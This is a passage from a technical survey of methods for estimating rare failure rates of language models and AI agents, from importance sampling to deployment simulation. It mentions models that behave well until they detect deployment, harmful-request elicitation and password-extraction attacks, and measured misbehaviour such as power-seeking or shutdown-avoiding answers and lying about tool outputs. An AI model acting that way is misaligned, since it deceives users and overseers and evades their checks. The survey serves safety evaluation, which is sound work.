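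Wu and Hilton also tested activation extrapolation, which can give an estimate without finding any input that produces the target. The method records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token, on ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this makes over four billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap would close.

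They measured errors with the loss t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows the average loss over eight types of input for models with one, two and four layers (stages of processing).

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
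| Activation extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates for the largest model were still rough. Its loss of 1.48 there is what a method would get if all its estimates were about four times too low, or about eleven times too high. The losses would be higher in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, which a real tester wouldn't have. Recombining activations improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, probably because of its assumption of independence.

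Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that it still prefers activation extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. For example, suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

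ARC worries about a model that looks for signs that it is in deployment and behaves well until it finds them. Testers could define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would need a definition of catastrophe that the model could not meet by accident on a strange input. They would also need a far better method than the ones in the table, which Wu and Hilton tested only on single tokens and on inputs with independent tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, later work by Cao and others has reduced the computation needed, but for the same kind of problem.

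### Rare replies from larger models

Most of the work from 2026 keeps the prompt fixed and studies the model's random choices as it writes a reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

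Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing replies from altered copies of the models that give harmful answers more often. Estimates from 1,000 weighted replies per request mostly agreed with plain estimates from 10,000 replies by the original models. They say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They had similar success with two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, but tested only 20 prompts for each.

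The comparison is weakest for the rarest replies. If a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 replies contains one on average, too few for a precise comparison. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the plain sample contained no harmful reply. They report some probabilities as low as five in a trillion, which a sample of 10,000 is far too small to check.

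Small changes to the prompt can matter more than any of these errors. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. No one had designed the rewordings to get past the model's safeguards. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words. Estimating that requires a further extrapolation across prompts.

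Yang and colleagues studied rarer events and checked their estimates more carefully. They estimated more than 300 probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and had an independent reference value for each probability. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often. For the events that were easiest to verify, which concern whether certain tokens appear, the method used on average 800 times less compute than plain sampling when the probability was below one in ten million, even counting the compute used to train the copy.

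With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. This is much better than a plain sample with no failures, but a developer could not rely on it to distinguish a rate of one in 10 million from one in 100 million. The training also needs a signal that points towards the failure. If the signal also favours some harmless outputs, the tester only wastes samples, but if it does not cover a kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low, as with the renamed servers.

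Two other groups used scores. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a tiny model that writes children's stories. Their rare events were extreme values of a readability index and of the text's log-probability, so the scores gave a natural measure of how close a story was to a rare event. Their method repeatedly cuts a story, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a rule that favours extreme scores. It then recovers the original probabilities by combining runs that favour extremes to different degrees. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They think the changes at each step are too local to reach isolated kinds of failure.

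Wang and colleagues apply subset simulation with a score learned from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. On images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation. They then estimated how often users would get a language model to break its rules if a known fraction of them, at least one in 1,000, were trying to. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. They also use labelled data to calculate a correction factor that converts a high score into a failure rate. This data must include real failures from the population in question, which do not exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

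Wang and colleagues prove a bound that holds even if the tester stops early. Under their assumptions, the chance that the running estimate is ever more than 20 times too high is at most 5%. But the bound doesn't limit how far too low the estimate can be, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A less safe version of a model can help estimate rare failure rates even without weights. In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri studied a range of models between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant. They found that once the models complied with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a roughly straight line towards the original model. They measured the rate where compliance was common, then extended the line to estimate the rate for the original model, where compliance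 was too rare to measure.

They report that their method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, but on an easier task than estimating the rate. They took prompts that the model had not complied with in 100 runs, and tested how well each method could separate those with at least one compliance in 100,000 runs from those with none. This test scores only the ranking of the prompts, so a method could score perfectly even if its estimate of every rate were ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe variant itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to bring a proposal closer to the original model.

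*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a similar line to estimate the rate itself. They object to reports that give the rate of a rare failure as zero, citing the safety report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which puts one at 0.0% of samples. In their main example, a model trained to write secure code sometimes writes code that compares two secrets in a way that leaks information through timing. The model typically doesn't make this mistake in 2,000 runs, but a less secure variant made it in 124 of 1,024.

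A line also needs a slope, and Reichherzer and colleagues get it from the same 124 failures. If α is the position along the range of models and P(α) is the failure rate there, then

slope of log P(α) = average, over failing outputs, of the slope of log P(output | α)

The models' token probabilities give every term on the right, so the tester doesn't have to measure the failure rate at a second position. Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Each estimate needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, and the method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

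The estimate may be wrong because the line bends or its slope is slightly off. If the failure rate is 12% in the less secure variant and one in 100,000 in the final model, a slope that is 10% too steep makes the estimate about 2.6 times too low. Rarer failures require extrapolating further, which makes the error larger.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. For short expressions that could fail in only one way, reweighting was more accurate than the line. For longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways, it was sometimes badly wrong, because the less secure variant did not always produce every kind of failure. This result shows the same weakness as the backup proposal, but in a real language model.

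### From outputs to harm

These language-model methods all estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output. Importance sampling requires the probability of each output under both the original model and the proposal, so an outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies can't use it. The methods also need a judge to decide which outputs count as failures, and for harmful replies the judge is usually another language model. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, an otherwise unbiased estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate will be about 100 times too high. Taking more samples won't correct this, because the judge will keep flagging harmless replies at the same rate.

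A longer episode also depends on things outside the model, such as a user's replies. Angell and colleagues show how their method would extend to a conversation. The probability of the whole conversation is the model's probabilities for its own messages multiplied by the user's probabilities for theirs. If the test changes only the model, the user's probabilities are the same in f(x) and g(x), so they cancel out of the weight. The tester doesn't need to know these probabilities, but still needs someone to write the user's messages. Angell and colleagues suggest a simulated user.

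The same cancellation applies to an agent at work in a company. The weights would contain no probabilities for disk failures or for an engineer noticing a mistake in time, so in principle a tester could estimate the full catastrophe rate p without a world model. But the tester would have to give control of a real company's systems to an agent altered to fail more often, and record the damage. The safe alternative is to simulate the company, but the estimate then depends on how accurately the simulation models disks, staff and customers.

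None of the language-model studies ran its altered models in a real environment. In the backup example, the company could use their methods to estimate that its agent gives a bad command once in ten million episodes, a rate that plain testing could hardly measure. The company would still need P(C | B), the chance that such a command ends in catastrophe, and some estimate of the harm from commands that look harmless.

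## Can the tail of the sample predict events beyond it?

Importance sampling can estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to make a language model misbehave. A developer who has done this for a thousand prompts still has to predict what will happen when users send a hundred thousand. Even if none of the thousand caused a failure, some were more likely to than others, and the highest elicitation probabilities may follow a pattern that continues beyond the sample. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, describes which patterns to expect.

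### Three patterns for the largest value

Suppose the values in a sample come independently from an exponential distribution, so P(X > x) = e^(−x). The largest of n values is below ln n + x with probability

(1 − e^(−x)/n)^n ≈ exp(−e^(−x))

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the largest value in a sample ten times larger has the same spread but is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) higher. An analyst can use this to predict the largest of a million values from a sample of a thousand.

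The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this result to other distributions. If the largest value, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must have one of three forms.

| Limiting form | Tail of the original distribution | Example | Effect of a tenfold larger sample on the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls roughly exponentially | Exponential | Adds a fixed amount |
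| Fréchet | Falls as a power law, x^(−α) | Pareto | Multiplies it by 10^(1/α) |
| Weibull | Stops at an upper limit | Uniform | Cuts the gap to the limit to a tenth |

The theorem describes how maxima are distributed in large samples, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. It does not determine which form of the distribution fits a particular data set, or how large a sample must be for that form to appear.

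### Extending a line from ten prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the Gumbel form to elicitation probabilities. Write q for the elicitation probability of one prompt, since p already stands for the catastrophe rate. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the deployment distribution and estimate q for each.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q). The score rises with q and can be any number, so every forecast converts back to a valid probability.
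3. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the highest as the level that a share 1/m of all prompts would reach, the next as the level for 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a · score + b, through these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back to q.

If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially, so the line should be straight. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by an analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

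Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 prompts, q is 0.000001 at the top one in 100 and 0.0001 at the top one in 1,000. Between these two points, −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln q by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | −ln q | Score | Highest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
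| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will cause a failure about once in 60 attempts. Adding up the probabilities for all 100,000 gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once. The original test, also with one reply per prompt, had about a 0.1% chance of containing a failure.

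### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

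The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, although 72% were off by less than one. The remaining 28% must therefore have been off by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Many of these errors probably concern probabilities too small to matter, because some of the true values were far below one in a trillion and the forecast probabilities differed from the true ones by less than 0.02 on average.

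These results are for the probability of one exact harmful sentence per topic, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers took 100 or 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no sampled prompt reached a 50% failure rate but one in the larger set did, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. Part of the improvement probably comes from the probabilities being larger, since 500 replies are too few to measure one in a million.

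Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and forecast the highest probability of a bad answer. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the situation where a developer most needs a forecast.

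Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the error of 0.05 but not the error of 0.14. It reports that 86% of forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, and the overall figure is 72%.

Most forecasts went no more than a thousand times beyond the sample, and the earlier and later prompts always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means six tenfold steps instead of two or three, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

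Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast without fitting a line. They estimated the elicitation probabilities of 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, then used them to predict the highest probability among the rest. If F is the share of sampled requests with a probability at or below some level, the predicted chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. The predictions matched the remaining 70% well. But if no sampled request exceeds the level, F is 1 and the formula gives zero for every n, so this method can't predict a probability higher than the highest in the sample.

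### When the line misses

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold the water is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal the drop.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed when the forecast of Jones and colleagues goes wrong. They split the error, measured in scores, into three main parts:

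forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing failures

The noise comes from chance differences between the prompts in the sample and those in deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor equal to the rate at which the highest score rises with ln n. The noise is positive on average, so the method tends to overpredict even when the true tail is straight. This is partly because the method fits ln(share) as a linear function of the score, then solves for the score. Random scatter makes the fitted line too flat, so the predicted scores rise too fast.

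For a deployment 100 times larger than the sample, the forecast score averages 2.1 scale units above the true one-in-n score. In the worked example one unit is 0.18, so a forecast with the average bias would put the worst of 100,000 prompts at about 6% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues also noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so at longer range.

The curvature term depends on how the true tail bends. The line is too low if each tenfold rise in prompts increases the highest score by more than the previous one did, and too high if the increases get smaller.

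The last term matters when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the trick, since 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90. Among 100,000 prompts, about ten would use it, causing five failures on average. If the sample missed the trick, the developer in the worked example would forecast a 1.7% failure probability for the worst prompt and a 10% chance of any failure. The true figures would be 50% and over 99%. Fitting a more flexible curve would not help, because none of the 1,000 sampled prompts would use the trick.

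Schwarzer and Niekum found severe underprediction with real prompts too. They took messages that users had sent to chatbots, kept those marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. The difference in prompts may explain why Jones and colleagues usually saw overprediction instead. They had one model write all the prompts on a given topic from one set of instructions, whereas real users have many different aims and ways of writing.

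### Training a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the existing forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of inputs into a small set representing the test and a larger set representing deployment. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the high scores in the larger set. A penalty keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was. Because a model that failed on nearly every input would also be easy to forecast, they block adjustments that would raise a risk score.

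In the first test, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an attack that the researchers had optimised by computer to extract the password. In the second test, a simulated agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid, and about one layout in 650 was full of traps. A sample of 96 layouts usually contained no trap-filled ones, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three.

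The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid, measured on passwords and layouts held back from training. The worst-case risk fell at least about as much as when the researchers simply trained the model to reduce risk. They also report better forecasts on the toxic prompts and for language models of up to eight billion parameters.

These tests are small, and in the two main ones the researchers had put the rare failures into the training pool themselves. A developer could use the method to make known kinds of failure easier to forecast. But if a kind of failure is missing from the pool, the training can't directly reduce the gap it causes.

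### When a few events cause most of the harm

The forecasts so far have treated failure as binary. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the economic cost of a failure may have a heavier tail than the probabilities they studied. Extreme value theory also applies to the harm H from an episode, and can extrapolate from recorded moderate losses to catastrophic ones.

The analyst chooses a level u that is high, but low enough for the record to contain a reasonable number of losses above it. For a wide class of distributions, the excess over u then approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

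P(H > u + y | H > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, harm has an upper limit, and if ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. To get the catastrophe rate p, the analyst evaluates the formula at y = c − u, where c is the catastrophe threshold, and multiplies the result by P(H > u).

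Suppose one episode in 1,000 causes a loss of more than $10,000, and above that level the chance of exceeding a loss h is proportional to h^(−α). The chance of a billion-dollar loss per episode is then about three in a billion if α is 1.1 and about three in 100 billion if α is 1.5.

The average excess over u is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. When ξ is 1 or more, so that α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. At α = 1, multiplying a loss by ten divides the chance of exceeding it by ten. Each tenfold range of losses, such as $10,000 to $100,000 or $100,000 to $1 million, then adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges. When the average is infinite, the sample mean is still finite, but it tends to keep growing as the record gets longer.

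*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, warns that many standard methods become inappropriate when the mean is infinite. One is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which financial regulators use to decide how much capital a bank should hold. It is much like E[H | H > c], and it can be infinite too.

A finite mean can be almost as hard to estimate. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the worst share s of episodes accounts for this fraction of the expected harm:

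s^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.1, the worst one in a million episodes account for (10^(−6))^0.091, or about 28%, of the total harm. A record of 10,000 episodes would typically miss all of this harm, even if the company recorded its losses carefully. With α = 2, the same fraction of episodes accounts for only 0.1% of the total.

### Putting a ceiling on harm

Real harm cannot be infinite, because no accident can kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, use such a ceiling to calculate a finite mean from data that seem to have an infinite one. If M is the ceiling and L is the smallest loss that counts, they replace each loss y with

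z = L − M · ln((M − y)/(M − L))

For losses y far below the ceiling M, z is almost the same as y, but z goes to infinity as y approaches M. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of the z values, convert the result back to ordinary losses, and calculate the mean. They call this the shadow mean because it includes possible disasters larger than any in the record.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to deaths in war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). When they included smaller conflicts, the shadow mean was almost three times the sample mean. In one calculation, with a ceiling of nine billion deaths, the mean for conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people was about 40 million deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics and points out that an analyst who ignored the size of the world's population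 could conclude from the data that the mean was infinite.

The ceiling guarantees a finite answer, but the accuracy of that answer still depends on the estimated shape of the tail. Researchers can estimate that shape for wars and epidemics from a long list of past disasters, but no such list exists for AI agents.

### Too few points for a power law

The exponent α is hard to estimate from a short record. For a pure power law, its standard error is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above u. If 50 such losses give an estimate of 1.3, the 95% range runs from 0.94 to 1.66. In the earlier example, a billion-dollar loss is about 4,000 times more likely if α is 0.94 than if it is 1.66. The mean loss is infinite when α is 1 or less, so 50 losses are too few to establish whether it is finite here.

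The tail may not be a power law. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured how serious language models' mistakes were, using 10,000 factual questions and a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. Automated judges scored answers from 21 models, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any model. For 13 models, the best fit was a stretched exponential, a curve that can fall more slowly than an exponential but eventually falls faster than any power law.

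Wang also used mistakes on easy questions to predict the number of serious mistakes on hard ones, with a formula that seismologists use for earthquake sizes. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and not clearly too high for any. Mistakes became rarer with severity at about the same rate on both sets of questions, so the tail kept its shape. The prediction failed mainly because hard questions produced more mistakes at every level of severity.

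Wang's results also depend on the chosen starting point of the tail. When each model had its own starting point, larger models had heavier tails, and the correlation between size and tail steepness was −0.56. When all models had the same low starting point, the correlation was +0.79, meaning larger models had lighter tails. The severity scale stops at 4, so the study cannot test how harm is distributed over the many orders of magnitude between a minor loss and a catastrophe.

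As with near misses, even a good fit to moderate losses helps predict catastrophes only if they arise in the same way. For example, engineers might have used a backup to reverse all 50 deletions in the company's record. A curve fitted to the staff time each recovery took could then predict the slowest recovery in the next thousand deletions, but not the loss from a deletion with no backup.

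## Can records of an earlier system predict harm from a new one?

A replacement agent will make different choices from the agent that produced a company's log of past episodes, so the old catastrophe rate may no longer apply. But the log still shows how the company's disks, staff and customers responded to each kind of command. Off-policy evaluation uses such records of one decision-making system to estimate how another would perform, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

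### Reweighting old episodes

An episode alternates between the system's actions, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the environment's responses, e₁, e₂ and so on. Write h₁ for the opening request, h₂ for everything the system has seen before its second action, and old(a | h) for the probability that the old system takes action a after seeing h. The probability of a whole episode x is then

P_old(x) = P(h₁) · old(a₁ | h₁) · P(e₁ | h₁, a₁) · old(a₂ | h₂) · P(e₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

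The formula for the new system is the same, with new(a | h) in place of old(a | h). Importance sampling weights each episode by its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's terms appear in both, so they cancel:

w(x) = [new(a₁ | h₁) / old(a₁ | h₁)] · [new(a₂ | h₂) / old(a₂ | h₂)] · …

The analyst multiplies the harm in each recorded episode by that episode's weight and averages the results. This method needs no world model, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, presents it as the basic unbiased estimator.

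Suppose the old agent shortened the backup period in one out of every 100 cost-cutting tasks, and the new agent would do so in one out of 20. The company has records of 100,000 tasks. The old agent shortened the period in 1,000 of them, and ten of these ended in lost data. Each of the ten gets a weight of 5, because the new agent is five times as likely to shorten the period. The estimated rate of data loss for the new agent is therefore 50 in 100,000, or one in 2,000. The company doesn't have to know how often disks fail or how quickly engineers notice a mistake. It can also make the estimate without deploying a dangerous agent, because it uses losses that have already happened.

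### What the records must contain

Records of an old system can predict harm from a new one only if the old system sometimes took the actions the new one would take. If the old agent never deleted a storage volume and the new one occasionally does, the records contain no information about what happens after a deletion. The weighted average leaves those episodes out, and the analyst can't tell from the result that they are missing. This is a serious limitation for safety because a new model's most worrying actions may be ones that earlier models could not carry out.

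The analyst also needs the probability of each action under both systems. A developer can log these probabilities for a language model, but a customer who sees only the model's replies can't. Errors in the probabilities matter most for unlikely actions. If the old agent's true probability of a command was one in 1,000 and the log records one in 2,000, every episode with that command gets double the weight it should.

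Finally, reweighting requires that nothing outside the record influenced both the action and the outcome. If engineers let the old agent shorten backup periods only for teams they knew had a second copy, and nobody logged the reason, reweighting would make a new agent that shortens them without approval look safe. An agent whose choices depend only on its logged input avoids this problem, but the environment must also respond the same way to both agents. If staff trust the new agent more and check its work less, the environment's terms no longer cancel.

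Even when all this holds, reweighting a record with no catastrophes gives an estimate of zero, because every term in the weighted average is zero. The analyst can still calculate an upper bound if no episode's weight can exceed some maximum W, because the new system's catastrophe rate is then at most W times the old one's. By the rule of three, m clean episodes give an upper bound of 3W/m on the new rate. With W = 5, a million clean episodes give a bound of 15 in a million.

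### Why long episodes are a problem

Weights are products, so they vary more as episodes get longer. Suppose that at each step the old agent is equally likely to choose either of two commands, while the new agent chooses the first one 66% of the time. The ratio at each step is then about 1.32 or 0.68. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the mean squares multiply, and after 100 steps the mean squared weight is

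1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

Dividing the number of old episodes by this figure gives roughly the number of new-system episodes that would provide as much information. For a million old episodes, that is about 73. An episode in which the system chose each command 50 times gets a weight of 0.005, while about half of the total weight falls on fewer than one episode in 1,000. The largest possible weight is more than a trillion, so the bound 3W/m is useless here.

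A language model's steps can be as small as single tokens. A mean squared ratio of only 1.01 per token compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, the length of a fairly long reply. So if two models differ slightly at every token, records from one are nearly useless for evaluating the other by this method.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which puts a lower bound on the new system's average score that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. According to *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020), they based the bound on truncated weights. Truncation keeps a few huge weights from dominating the average. If scores are never negative, truncation cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one.

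To apply this to catastrophes, the analyst can score each episode 1 if it was safe and 0 if it was not. A lower bound of 0.99 on the average score then means a catastrophe rate below 1%. A rate below one in a million requires a lower bound of 0.999999. If the weights have a standard deviation of just 1, the average over a million episodes has a standard error of about 0.001, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate.

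*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports a test in which the bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed near zero at every sample size, while another bound, which assumes that similar situations have similar values, rose to 0.85. The Thomas method could need ten million recorded episodes to produce a tight bound. It is more practical when an episode contains a single decision, such as which search results to show. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses bounds of this kind to decide when to deploy a new model for such single-decision problems, but it also warns of high variance when the logged probabilities are small.

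Other methods reduce the variance by bringing in knowledge of the environment:

- *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) fits a model of the environment to the records and uses resampled data to measure the uncertainty. This needs far less data than importance sampling, but the bounds are only approximate.
- *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) drops the ratios for situations in which the system's choice doesn't affect the result. An analyst could ignore how the agent words its reports, for example, but not how it renames servers, and would have to know the difference.
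- *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) compares how often each system reaches a given state, instead of multiplying ratios along the whole path. Its error bound grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. But the records must contain the same states many times, and long conversations hardly ever repeat.

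Because the environment's terms cancel, the estimate doesn't require a world model in principle. But when episodes are long, an analyst needs some of the knowledge a world model would provide to get a usable estimate.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer who has the new model can run it instead of reweighting the old one's replies. Williams and colleagues do this with deployment simulation, a method they published in June 2026.

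OpenAI first draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking. OpenAI then finalizes the instructions for a grading model, which counts each known kind of misbehaviour in the replies. The resulting rates are the forecasts for the new model after release. Once the model is released, the same grader labels real conversations with it so that OpenAI can check each forecast.

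In off-policy evaluation, the earlier replies in the prefix need weights because the older model wrote them and the new one might have led the conversation elsewhere. The final reply needs no weight because the new model wrote it. Deployment simulation treats all the prefix weights as 1, which keeps the variance from growing very large but biases the estimate if the new model would produce different conversations. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

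Their data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content or sensitive conversations, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

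### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation did best at predicting whether the rate of a given kind of disallowed content would rise or fall from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It was right in 7 of 13 cases (54%).

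Williams and colleagues list every case in an appendix, and the details make the gap less impressive. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. Nine of the 13 large changes come from releases made before the team ran the simulations.

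GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because the team put its forecasts and statistical tests on public record before seeing the results. The team first compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds but not on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence). The team then compared the simulation with forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, which exist for only nine kinds. The simulation did better for six of them and on average (p = 0.047).

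Williams and colleagues say the second result is not confirmatory. They had improved their simulation and revised the forecasts in April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected errors in the figures for both alternatives. The original forecasts, made before the release and scored the same way, had p-values of 0.64 and 0.13, so they did not clearly beat either alternative.

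The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

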